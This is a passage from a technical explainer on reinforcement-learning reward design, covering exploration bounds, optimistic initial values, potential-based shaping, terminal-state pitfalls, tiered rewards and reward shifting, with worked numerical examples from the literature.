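The argument also implies that the number of state-action pairs multiplied by the greatest distance to the goal is a better guide to difficulty than n alone. The ten-move task has 20 pairs and a greatest distance of 10, so the product is 200. This is not far above the 90 steps the unlucky robot took.

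This worst-case order of growth can't be improved. Koenig and Simmons describe a row of n states in which the agent can go forward by one or jump back to any earlier state. An agent that doesn't know what its actions do until it tries them can need (n³ − n)/6 steps to reach the end, or 220 with 11 states. It can need that many even if it draws a map as it goes, because a map doesn't help it choose among untried actions.

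A map can still help a lot in other layouts. For one family of tasks, their formulas imply that with 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 steps, while a version that uses a map to take the shortest known route to its next untried action needs at most 3,974. Koenig also gives a bound of order n² for value iteration, a related method in which the agent looks one step ahead before choosing an action.

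These bounds apply to reaching a goal once and don't guarantee that the agent has found the shortest path by then. Koenig and Simmons designed a separate algorithm, bi-directional Q-learning, to find optimal paths from every state.

### Starting the estimates high

The step penalty works because it soon makes a tried action look worse than an untried one. Setting the initial Q-values high has the same effect under a goal reward. Koenig proves that if the Q-values start at 1 instead of 0, discounted Q-learning with a goal reward also has a bound of order n³.

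Take γ = 0.9 and start the three-cell corridor at 1/γ, or 1.11. The first move back lowers its own estimate to 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, while going forward stays at 1.11, so the robot tries going forward next. In fact it makes the same six moves as before. At every point, its Q-values correspond to those of a robot with a discounted step penalty through the formula

step-penalty value = (γ × goal-reward value − 1)/(1 − γ)

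A goal-reward value of 1.11 corresponds to a step-penalty value of 0, and a goal-reward value of 1 corresponds to −1. Because the formula is a straight line with a positive slope, it never changes which action has the higher value. The formula also still holds when values are averaged, so the two learners' values keep matching at any learning rate. Koenig prefers initial values of 1 because that number doesn't depend on γ, and the bound is of the same order for either starting value.

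Researchers call such starting values optimistic, meaning that they are at least as high as the true values. The usual starting value is zero, which is pessimistic under a goal reward. A step penalty helps exploration by making every true value negative, so that zero is optimistic.

For the same reason, storing past moves and replaying them to the learner, a common way to speed up training, doesn't help the agent reach the goal for the first time when only the goal gives a reward and the value estimates start at zero. Until that first success, every replayed move has a reward of 0 and leads to a state with an estimated value of 0, so the estimates don't change.

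### What shifting every reward does

The same idea applies to any rewards in a task that never ends. Suppose one learner starts its Q-values at zero and gets 1 less than the original reward on every step, while a second learner gets the original rewards but starts its Q-values at 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

The second learner's Q-values are then always exactly 100 higher, because its target has a reward 1 higher and a next-state value 100 higher, and 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The gaps between actions are the same for both learners, so given the same random outcomes they make the same choices, whether they always take the action with the highest Q-value or sometimes explore at random. Shifting the rewards down only makes the learner more optimistic about what it hasn't tried.

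This equivalence fails when there is a terminal state, because both learners assign that state a value of 0. The second learner would have to assign it a value of 100 to keep the 100-point difference.

In the three-cell corridor with a goal reward and α = 1, the first learner receives a shifted reward of 0 when it first reaches the charger. Its estimate for that move stays at 0 while its other estimates are falling below zero, so the charger immediately looks like the best option. The second learner's estimate for entering the charger drops from 100 to 1 while its other estimates are still close to 100, so on the next run it avoids the charger and goes back and forth between A and B. An estimate that starts at 100 and shrinks by 1% at a time takes 459 reductions to fall below 1, so the robot makes hundreds of moves before the charger looks attractive again. Starting the estimates at 1, as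 Koenig suggests, avoids this.

When episodes can end, lowering every reward by 1 makes the learner optimistic, but it also biases the learner toward ending the episode sooner. On the staircase, this bias favours the fall. High initial Q-values would have encouraged the same exploration without changing which policy is best.

### When actions have random results

The correspondence between shifted rewards and initial values holds for each update separately, so it also holds when transitions are random. The n³ bound does not carry over to random transitions, and Koenig left extending it to future work.

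One obstacle is that bad luck can push an action's estimated value below its true value. Suppose a shortcut leads with equal probability to a cell 2 moves from the charger or one 10 moves away. At −1 per step, its true value is −1 − 6 = −7, while a reliable detour is worth −9. If the learning rate is 1 and the shortcut turns out badly on the first try, its estimate falls to −11. A robot that always takes the action with the higher estimate will eventually settle on the detour and may never try the shortcut again. Researchers call this sticking. A smaller learning rate averages over more tries, but the robot then needs many more of them.

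In 2005, Lim and DeJong, in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, recovered part of the argument. They assume that every Q-value starts at or above its true value and that the learning rate is constant and satisfies

α ≤ 2ε²(1 − γ)²/(V² ln(2/δ))

where V is the largest possible size of a return. After each update, the Q-values are then no more than ε below their true values, with probability at least 1 − δ. This limits how badly luck can mislead the agent.

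The condition is very strict, though. With γ = 0.9, rewards no larger than 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the learning rate has to be about 0.00005, roughly a thousandth of the 0.05 that Lim and DeJong used in their experiments. The guarantee applies to each update separately, so the chance of at least one failure grows over a long run. It also covers only the estimates and doesn't limit how many steps the agent takes to reach the goal.

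For some tasks, no such limit could be small. If each correct move in the ten-move task worked only half the time and otherwise sent the robot back to the start, even the best policy would take 2,046 steps on average. Polynomial bounds for random environments therefore need some relaxation. Lim and DeJong describe earlier algorithms that learn a model of the environment and, with high probability, find in polynomial time a policy nearly as good as the best of those whose average returns settle reasonably quickly. These algorithms have their own rules for when to explore, so they don't rely on a step penalty to make them do it.

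*Relating RL to Planning* (2026) returns to the link with planning, analysing first deterministic and then random environments with physically motivated costs in place of arbitrary rewards and discounts. Its costs can be zero as well as positive, which matters for exploration because Koenig's results extend to unequal penalties only if every action has one. If an agent's estimates started at zero and it found a loop of zero-cost moves, the estimates for those moves would stay at zero and the agent could go round the loop forever.

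### Neural networks and policy gradients

The n³ argument requires a table with a separate entry for each action, so that trying one action doesn't change the estimates for the others. A neural network computes all its estimates from shared weights, so lowering the estimate for one action can also lower the estimates for actions the agent has never tried. The optimism about those actions may then disappear before it leads the agent to try them.

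The equivalence also holds for a neural network. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward affects training in the same way as adding a fixed 100 to the network's output, because the error in each update is the same. As with a table, the equivalence fails if the task has terminal states with a value of zero.

Exponential search is also less common in practice than the ten-move example might suggest. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) argues that agents that explore at random often succeed because, in many environments, they need only estimate how well each action turns out when all later actions are random, then plan ahead a few steps or none at all.

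The plain corridor is an easy case of this kind. After moving forward from the second of the six cells, a robot moving at random needs another 24 steps on average to reach the charger, compared with 30 after moving back. A robot that measured these averages and always chose the move with the lower one would drive straight to the charger. The paper's bounds are exponential only in the number of lookahead steps the task requires, called the "effective horizon", which is usually much shorter than the episode. The results of the paper's simplified algorithm also correlated strongly with those of DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and PPO (a widely used policy-gradient method).

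Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, making an action more likely when the return that followed was better than expected. They don't keep a table of values in which untried actions start at zero. Suppose each attempt at the ten-move task stops after ten steps. A random policy succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, but under a step penalty every attempt returns −10, including the successful one, so the method has nothing to learn from. With a longer limit, a success can end early and score better than a failure, but all the failures still have the same return. These methods commonly subtract the average return, which leaves almost no signal until the first success.

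Many policy-gradient methods, including PPO as usually run, also train a second network to predict returns. If its predictions start near zero, a step penalty makes the first actions do worse than predicted, so training makes them less likely. This resembles the push towards untried actions in Q-learning, but it fades as the predictions improve, and the n³ bound doesn't cover this effect.

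## What theory says about adding guidance without changing the goal

If an agent rarely reaches its goal, a designer can help it by also rewarding progress. These extra rewards can change which policy is best, but one form never does, provided the designer handles the end of the episode correctly.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

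An example with invented numbers shows why circling earned more reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and loses nothing for moving away. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer and then about 60 metres further away, so the agent earns about 60 points per lap. This is only about a third as much per metre as riding straight, but the straight ride ends after earning 1,000 points, and a circling bicycle passes that total on its 17th lap.

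Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduces the problem to four states in a row, followed by the goal. Each move loses 1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. To encourage the agent, the designer adds 3 points to every earlier forward move. Moving forward now earns 2 points and moving back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point from each round trip between two states.

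An agent beside the goal can finish now for a reward of 100, or first step back (−1) and forward again (+2) for a total of 101. Without discounting, each extra loop adds 1, so the agent always gains by looping again. With γ = 0.99, the detour is worth −1 + 1.98 + 98.01 = 98.99, so the agent should finish now. The detour becomes the better choice when γ is above about 0.995.

A loop that gains points is therefore a defect in the reward, but it doesn't always change the best policy. Randløv and Alstrøm noted that their reward function rewarded the circling, but circling may have been either the best policy or just one that the learner found early and kept.

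### Rewarding the change in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to reward progress without this risk. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential (Φ is the Greek letter phi). A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping without discounting, each state's potential works like height on a hill. The agent gains extra reward by climbing and loses the same amount by coming down, so a walk that ends where it began earns no extra reward overall. The condition to check in this case, given in lecture slides from Brown University (2024), is that the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero.

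The proof is short. If an episode passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the extra rewards add

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

to the return. Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. For an episode of N steps,

extra return = γᴺ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent can't influence the first state, so if the last state has a potential of zero, every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. In a discounted task that never ends, the first term approaches zero as N grows. The cancellation happens on every possible path, so it also holds on average when actions have random results.

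The designer can repair the bicycle's reward by setting the potential to minus the distance to the goal. If we ignore discounting, a lap now earns 60 points and loses 60, while the ride to the goal still earns 1,000. Klassen repairs his row of states with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still earns 2 points, but a backward move now loses 4, so a loop loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

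The γ in the formula is easy to leave out. Suppose two neighbouring states have potentials of 0 and 10, and γ = 0.9. If the designer rewards the plain difference, going up earns 10 and coming back a step later loses 10, discounted to 9, so the agent gains 1 from the loop. With the correct formula, going up earns 9 and coming back still loses a discounted 9, so the agent gains nothing.

The guarantee also covers policies that are not optimal. Klassen points out that if terminal states have zero potential, the value of every policy from a state s changes by exactly −Φ(s), so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

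Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, adding this kind of extra reward is the only change a designer can safely make without knowing more about the environment. Any other addition will change the best policy in some environment. With more knowledge, other additions can be safe. For example, a designer who knows that backing into the corridor's wall is never useful can penalise it freely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

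### What happens at the end of an episode

The proof requires the last state to have a potential of zero. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy can change if this potential is not zero.

Suppose the corridor with the staircase has a goal reward and no discounting. To get the robot moving, the designer sets each cell's potential to its distance from the starting cell. The charger is 5 cells from the start, and the foot of the stairs is, say, 8.

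| Reward | Drive to the charger | Fall on the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward alone | 1 | 0 |
| With a potential of 5 at the charger and 8 at the foot of the stairs | 6 | 8 |
| With a potential of 0 at both | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the robot earns the most by falling down the stairs, even though the designer used the correct formula on every step. Setting both terminal potentials to zero fixes this. The step into the charger then earns 1 − 4 = −3. This doesn't discourage the robot from reaching the charger, because it only takes back the 4 bonus points that the robot collected on the way.

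Grześ's example has one exit with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With a discount factor of γ, the agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever 1,000γ is greater than 100 + 10γ. This is true for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, and almost every discount factor used in practice is higher than that.

Without discounting, potential-based shaping preserves the best policy if all terminal states share the same potential and every policy under comparison eventually finishes. Klassen's repaired example leaves a potential of 9 at the goal, but this doesn't change the best policy because there is only one goal. With discounting, even a shared potential can change the best policy, because the agent influences when it receives that potential.

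If γ = 0.99 and every non-terminal state has a potential of 100, each step before the last earns 99 − 100 = −1, the same as an ordinary step penalty. Terminal states should have a potential of zero, so the last step earns −100. In the corridor, falling on the first step then loses 100 points. Driving to the charger in five steps also loses 100, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0.96 × 100 comes to 100 before the discount factors are rounded. The agent therefore gains nothing by ending the episode early. An ordinary step penalty subtracts only 1 on the last step, as though the terminal state also had a potential of 100, and this smaller final penalty causes the termination bias.

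The same applies to episodes cut off by a time limit. If the algorithm assigns zero value to the state where the episode is cut off, Grześ requires that state's potential to be zero in that episode, even if it is nonzero in episodes that pass through the state. Otherwise the agent can gain by being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

### Shaping as a set of first guesses

If shaping leaves every preference between policies unchanged, it can only help by changing how the agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) shows that, for Q-learning and related methods, potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the initial Q-values.

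He compared two learners. One starts its Q-values at zero and receives the shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards but starts every Q-value in state s at Φ(s). If both get the same experience, the second learner's estimates stay exactly Φ(s) higher, because its update targets are also Φ(s) higher and both learners' estimates therefore change by the same amount.

The gap is the same for every action in a state, so both learners rank the actions identically. They also behave identically if they sometimes explore at random, or if they choose actions with probabilities that depend only on the differences between Q-values. The equivalence described earlier, between lowering every reward and starting the estimates high, is the special case in which every state has the same potential.

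A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually replaces it. This means a designer can't use one to add a lasting preference. However low the carpet's potential, the robot won't learn to stay off it for good, because it will eventually learn that the original reward doesn't penalise being there. The designer has to put that preference into the original reward.

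The best first guess is the right answer. Klassen notes that if Φ(s) equals the true value of each state, all the values that remain to be learned are zero. In the corridor with an undiscounted step penalty, this potential is simply minus the number of moves to the charger. The same potential works badly with a discounted goal reward. From the second cell, four moves from the charger, the rewards including the shaping are:

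| Move from the second cell | Step penalty, no discounting | Goal reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0 | 1.3 |
| Wait | −1 | 0.4 |
| Back | −2 | −0.5 |

In the middle column, only wrong moves lose reward, and they lose it immediately. So a learner that starts with all its estimates at zero and always takes the action with the highest estimate makes each mistake in this cell at most once.

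In the last column, waiting earns points. If that learner happens to wait first, its estimate for waiting rises above the zero it assumes for the other moves, so it waits again. The estimate climbs towards 4, and the robot never moves. The theorem holds, because going forward is still the best policy, with a true value of 4.73, but the learner never tries it. Even if it went forward once by chance, its estimate for that move would at first rise to no more than 1.3.

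In Wiewiora's terms, the designer has started the estimates in that cell at −4 when its true value is 0.73. He warned about this, citing Koenig and Simmons's finding that pessimistic starting values can make the search for a goal exponentially long. A bad potential can't change the best policy, but it can make learning slower than no guidance at all.

For a table of Q-values, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly and leaving the rewards unchanged. With continuous states there is no such table, and he thinks shaping might still have an advantage there.

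Grześ describes a case where most of the potential has no effect. R-max is an algorithm that learns a model of the environment, plans with it, and assumes the best possible outcome for anything it hasn't tried enough. Its planner works out the full consequences of the states it already knows, so only the potentials of unknown states can affect where the agent goes.

### Should a reward describe the means?

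Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. In their chess example, an agent rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

Randløv (1998) made a similar case in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). She acknowledged that sparse feedback is partly to blame for slow learning, but thought it had an enormous practical advantage. The designer has to say only which situations are good or bad, so the agent can find solutions that nobody knows. Her evidence was Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which needed over a million games against itself to learn. It played one opening position differently from the experts, and later analysis showed that its move was better.

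Guidance is useful because many agents would never reach the goal without it. An online textbook from the University of Queensland introduces shaping as a response to sparse rewards, which make early learning difficult because the agent has not yet found any. In the ten-move task, random search took 2,046 steps on average to reach the goal.

How much guidance helps depends a lot on how often an untrained agent gets useful feedback. A backgammon game always has a winner, so even two very weak players produce a result to learn from. Learning to balance a bicycle also provides frequent feedback. Randløv's agent received a penalty only when it fell, but at first it fell almost immediately, and its longest ride in the first 151 attempts was 7 metres. It learned to balance after about 500 falls. An agent that can barely balance will hardly ever reach a distant goal, so it made sense for Randløv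 to add guidance for steering but use only the penalty for balancing.

Potential-based shaping removes part of the disagreement. Sutton and Barto suggest putting prior knowledge in the initial policy or the initial value estimates instead of the reward, and Wiewiora's result means that shaping with a potential has the same effect as changing the initial value estimates. Sutton and Barto's objection applies to guidance that changes which policy is best.

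### When a small reward for the means is costly

How much harm such guidance does depends on the environment. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give an example where rewarding useful intermediate steps produces the worst possible behaviour, rather than the slight inefficiency one might expect.

They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. ("Terminal" here has nothing to do with terminal states, and the task in their example never ends.) Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. In the second case, an assistant that assumes the person likes vegetables will keep serving them when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

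The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M. After that it returns to the common state.

Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. A full circuit lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 because reaching it is a sign of progress. The circuit then earns 105 points in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The agent stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can have. Any mistaken reward above about 0.99 has the same effect, even though this threshold is less than a hundredth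 of the reward at the terminal goal.

Marklund and colleagues define the degree of confusion as β (beta) in

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where the value of a state includes the rewards it leads to. Rescaling the mistaken reward or adding a constant to it makes no difference, because the task never ends. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the agent stays at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

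Still, for any given environment, a small enough β is harmless. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the policy goes wrong when β passes about 2%. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the milder numbers in the paper's diagrams, the threshold is about 13%.

They identify two properties of the environment that make a slight confusion costly:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

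The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely but leave a general theorem to future work. They also say their definition of confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

The mistaken reward can also be learned rather than written by hand. Rewards are commonly learned by asking people to choose between short stretches of behaviour, on the assumption that they compare only the rewards within each stretch. But people also consider what each stretch is likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this when choosing between single moves, then with enough data the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. In the three-state example, this reward again leads the agent to stay at the instrumental goal. With longer stretches, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and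 value.

The same values would do no harm if used as a potential. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the instrumental goal's value is about 97 points above that of the common state. The agent would therefore get 97 extra points for moving from the common state to the instrumental goal and nothing for staying there. It would get another 2 for moving on to the terminal goal and lose 99 on returning to the common state, so each circuit would add nothing. A designer can do this only after separating the means from the ends, which is hard when the reward comes from human choices that mix the two.

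## Experiments on small test problems

In a maze with a few dozen cells, a researcher can calculate the best policy exactly. If an agent fails, the researcher can tell whether the reward made the wrong policy optimal or the agent hasn't learned the right one yet. Small problems also take so little compute that researchers can run them thousands of times, which averages out luck.

### Sixty states in a row

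In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman compared rewards that all make the same policy optimal. They counted the steps on which the action with the highest Q-value matched that policy. They couldn't compare total reward, because a reward function that gives higher numbers doesn't necessarily help an agent learn better.

They thought two properties of a reward would predict this count. The first is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. When the gap is small, a small error in the agent's estimates can make it choose the wrong action. The second is the subjective discount, the lowest discount factor that leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent still learns with the original discount factor. When the subjective discount is low, the right action looks best even to an agent that barely looks ahead.

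On the grid with two exits, rewards with a low subjective discount usually led to faster learning. The rewards that the optimisation procedure chose for this grid produced 88,364 correct actions in 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the usual rewards of −0.04, +1 and −1, a 29% reduction in mistakes. But among rewards generated with a range of subjective discounts, learning was fastest at an intermediate value.

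The main comparison used a row of 60 states with a discount factor of γ = 0.95. The agent starts at the left end and can move left or right, and the goal is at the right end. The combined reward gives −1 per step and +1 at the goal.

| Reward | Action gap | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 0.0024 | Not defined |
| Step penalty | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
| Both together | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |

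The agent learned at about the same speed with the step penalty as with the combined reward, and more slowly with the goal reward. Sowerby and his co-authors required a gap of at least 0.01, and the goal reward's gap is already smaller than that at γ = 0.95, so the goal reward has no subjective discount.

These gaps are smallest in the first state, 59 moves from the goal, where moving left wastes a step. Under the step penalty, a wasted step adds one more penalty at the end of the trip, discounted over 59 steps to 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. Under the goal reward, a wasted step reduces a reward worth 0.0485 by 5%, or 0.0024.

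The action gap doesn't explain why the step penalty did better. Raising the goal reward from 1 to 20 would also give a gap of 0.0485, but it would multiply every estimate by 20, so the agent would choose the same actions as before. The step penalty probably did better because penalties make untried actions look better than tried ones, as Koenig and Simmons identified. Sowerby and his co-authors avoid part of this problem by keeping all rewards between −1 and +1.

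The next test had a subgoal at every third state, 19 in all. One reward function gave −0.7 at each subgoal, −1 at other states and +1 at the goal. The agent learned more slowly with this reward function than with no subgoal rewards. It learned much faster when the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal than when they were equal.

When all subgoals give the same reward, loitering near one is almost as good as making progress. An agent that steps back and forth between a subgoal and the next state loses 0.85 points per step on average, while one that keeps moving right loses 0.90. Moving right is still the best policy because the penalties eventually stop, but at the first subgoal its advantage over stepping back once is only about 0.004. When each subgoal gives a larger reward than the one before, loitering is no longer almost as good.

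In the last test, every state had its own reward. The optimisation produced values in a sawtooth pattern, with a subjective discount of only 0.2128. Rewards climbing steadily from −1 to just below zero would have increased by less than 0.02 per state, whereas a sawtooth allows larger increases between occasional drops. All the rewards before the goal were negative, so the agent had no reason to prefer them to finishing. This is the dense reward mentioned earlier that did much better than one with an action gap near zero.

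### Rewards in tiers

To use the optimisation procedure, a designer must know the desired policy and how the environment responds to every action. A designer who knows that much may have little need for a learning agent. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) looked for a rule that requires less knowledge.

A designer using their method sorts the states into tiers, from worst to best, and gives every state in a tier the same reward. With three tiers (obstacles, ordinary states and goals), the rewards must satisfy

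obstacle reward < ordinary reward/(1 − γ) < goal reward

Reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the task. The middle term is the return from wandering among ordinary states forever, so the goal has to be better than that and an obstacle has to be worse.

This rules out the incentive to jump into a pit. With a step penalty of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that wanders forever gets a return of −10, so the pit's reward must be below −10. In the earlier pit example, which had no discounting, any reward below −1.8 was enough. The tier rule is stricter because it has to work for any layout.

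Zhou, Raman and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is Pareto-optimal, which here means that no other policy reaches the goal sooner and more reliably while also avoiding obstacles for longer. The guarantee doesn't determine how the agent trades these two aims against each other, but it does exclude many policies that plausible rewards produce. When the team drew 1,000 random rewards for the grid with two exits, always ranking the bad exit below ordinary squares and the goal above them, 90.5% led to a policy that some other policy beat on both counts. For example, with −1 at the bad exit, −0.9 at ordinary squares and 0 at the goal, the penalty for two wasted steps is larger than the penalty for the bad exit.

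With more than three tiers, all rewards must be zero or negative, and one step in a tier must lose more reward than staying in the next tier forever. At γ = 0.9, this makes the penalty in each tier at least ten times the penalty in the next. With the team's settings, the six tiers of one task have rewards of about −1,111, −111, −11.1, −1.1, −0.1 and 0, so the step penalty shrinks as the agent makes progress.

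In that task, an agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. The team compared tiered rewards with two baselines:

- a reward of −1 per step and +1 at the goal
- the same reward plus potential-based shaping, with each state's tier reward as its potential

Q-learning was fastest with the tiered reward. When all estimates started at zero, shaping was orders of magnitude slower than even the plain step penalty. The team attributes this to the positive reward that shaping gives for staying within a tier. In the lowest tier, this reward is about 111 points per step, so the agent has little reason to try anything new.

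In Wiewiora's terms, this potential starts the estimates in the lowest tier at about −1,111, but no true value can be below −10 with a penalty of −1 per step and γ = 0.9. The test therefore shows that a badly scaled potential does harm, and a better one might have done well. Shaping improved when the team started all estimates at 100,000, but the tiered reward was still fastest.

Another reason the tiered reward did better than the step penalty is that it gave the agent information about the flags, which the step penalty did not.

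The team also trained PPO agents from images in three small mazes, including one where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. With three tiers, the tiered reward ended ahead of both baselines in each maze, although results varied widely between runs in a maze of four rooms. The listed discount factor for these agents is 0.5, which the team chose to keep the tiers' rewards from growing too far apart. With that discount factor, a step penalty gives almost no information far from the goal. Under the baseline's −1 per step and +1 at the goal, being 20 moves away is only about three millionths of a point better than being 21 away. If the baselines used the same discount factor, the comparison favoured the tiered reward.

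In the simpler grids, more tiers usually reduced the number of steps the agent took to reach the goal for the first time. In the four-room maze, five tiers were best, and performance fell with seven or nine. The team suspects that rounding caused the drop, because they rescaled all rewards to lie between −1 and 0, which left the best tiers almost indistinguishable. With nine tiers and γ = 0.99, the penalty in the second-best tier would shrink to about 10⁻¹⁴.

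### Resets as a test of exploration

A step penalty should help most when the goal is hard to find. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn tested this indirectly in their 2026 study of random resets.

The experiments used MountainCar, a standard problem in which a car's engine is too weak to drive straight up out of a valley to the goal, so the car has to roll back and forth to build up speed. A harder version extended the valley to the left, which gave the car more room to wander away from the goal. DQN agents were trained with either +1 at the goal or −1 per step, and on each step the car was returned to its starting point with a small fixed probability. The experiments included 2,048 agents for each reset rate.

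| Valley | +1 at the goal | −1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Extended | Moderate reset rates sped up learning | Little effect, and some harm at the highest rates |
| Standard | No benefit | No benefit |

With the goal reward in the extended valley, moderate resets brought the car back from long, useless trips and let it reach the goal more often, but very frequent resets interrupted the car before it could build up speed. In the standard valley, the car found the goal without resets.

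There was apparently no problem for the resets to fix under the step penalty, which suggests that the penalty had already made the goal easier to find. This evidence is useful because the n³ bound for step penalties applies only to tabular methods, and these agents used neural networks. Termination bias can't explain the result, because a reset didn't end the episode or change any estimate, so the car couldn't use it to escape the penalty.

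The experiment is less informative about which reward is better overall, because Zhou and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reward, and the learning rate for the step penalty was 40 times higher. Separate tuning makes each comparison of reset rates fairer, but a direct comparison of the two rewards would also compare different settings.

Under a goal reward, finding the goal is only part of the delay in learning. In an open grid with the goal 40 moves away, the group made agents move entirely at random during training, so nothing an agent learned could help it search. Resets still sped up learning by more than they sped up the search. They cut out long detours, and with shorter successful trips, information about the goal spread back towards the start in fewer episodes.

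A third task tested the discount factor. An agent had to pass a cliff while wind occasionally blew it towards the edge, and a fall subtracted 100 points and returned it to the start. Lower discount factors made a longer, safer route optimal, because the penalty for a fall comes immediately while the reward of 10 at the goal comes later. In the trap example, discounting had favoured the risky route. Changing the discount factor had almost no effect on how quickly the agent learned its best route. Sowerby and his co-authors assumed that lower discount factors speed up convergence, but this result suggests that the assumption doesn't hold for every task and measure.

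### Shifting every reward by a constant

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, tested the effect of adding the same constant to every reward. They argued that a negative constant encourages exploration, because it has the same effect as starting with high value estimates, and that a positive constant makes the learner more cautious about actions it hasn't tried.

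Their results mostly fit this account. In mazes with +1 at the goal, a negative shift made no difference at sizes up to 10 but sped up learning at sizes 15 and 20. DQN also learned faster with a shift of −0.5 in MountainCar and several small room-navigation tasks. In tests that combined shifts with a curiosity bonus, constants from −1 to −2.5 worked well, while much larger ones caused too much exploration.

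The curiosity bonus rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. Every state is unfamiliar at the start of training, so the bonus acts like a positive shift. Adding it to DQN slowed learning. When Sun and colleagues subtracted a constant so that the bonus was never positive, the combination performed better than DQN alone.

Positive shifts helped when the agent learned only from a fixed record of past behaviour. An agent in that setting can't correct an overestimate of an unfamiliar action by trying it. Sun and colleagues added 8 to every reward in most of these tests, 1 in one case and as much as 50 in another. The right size varied by task, and they acknowledge that there is no theory for choosing it.

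They also claim that adding a constant b to every reward doesn't change the best policy. They argue that this adds b/(1 − γ) to every Q-value, which is correct only if episodes never end. They don't discuss termination. The code page for the published version, *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL*, recommends adding the constant to the reward after every step, with no correction when an episode ends.

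Whether this matters depends on the task:

- **Mazes and room navigation.** The goal is the only way to finish, apart from time limits, so a negative shift works as an ordinary step penalty and the shortest route stays best.
- **Simulated robot arms.** Sun and colleagues compared −1 before success and 0 after it with 0 before and +1 after. Learning was much slower with the second version. These benchmarks normally run for a fixed number of steps, so the shift leaves the best policy alone and the difference comes from learning.
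- **Simulated walking and hopping.** Episodes normally end when the robot falls. With γ = 0.99, adding 8 per step makes staying upright forever worth an extra 800 points. The positive shift may have helped by making the learner cautious, as Sun and colleagues argue, or by rewarding it for not falling.

Following the code page's advice on the staircase could make the fall the best choice. With +1 at the charger and no discounting, subtracting c from every reward makes the drive worth 1 − 5c and the fall worth −c, so the fall is better when c is above 0.25. Sun and colleagues' standard shift for DQN was 0.5.

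Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014), in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, had already used a similar shift and corrected for this. They divided every reward by the size of the first non-zero reward the agent received, then subtracted 1 − γ. When an episode ended early, they also subtracted what the agent would have lost by continuing to the time limit, so it couldn't avoid the shift by finishing early. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps left, this extra subtraction is 0.63 points.

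The method was tested on two Atari games. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a road, the agent found the reward sooner. *Freeway* episodes always last 8,195 steps, so the game couldn't be used to test the correction. In *Private Eye*, the agent took longer to learn that some states were bad, which is a known drawback of optimism.

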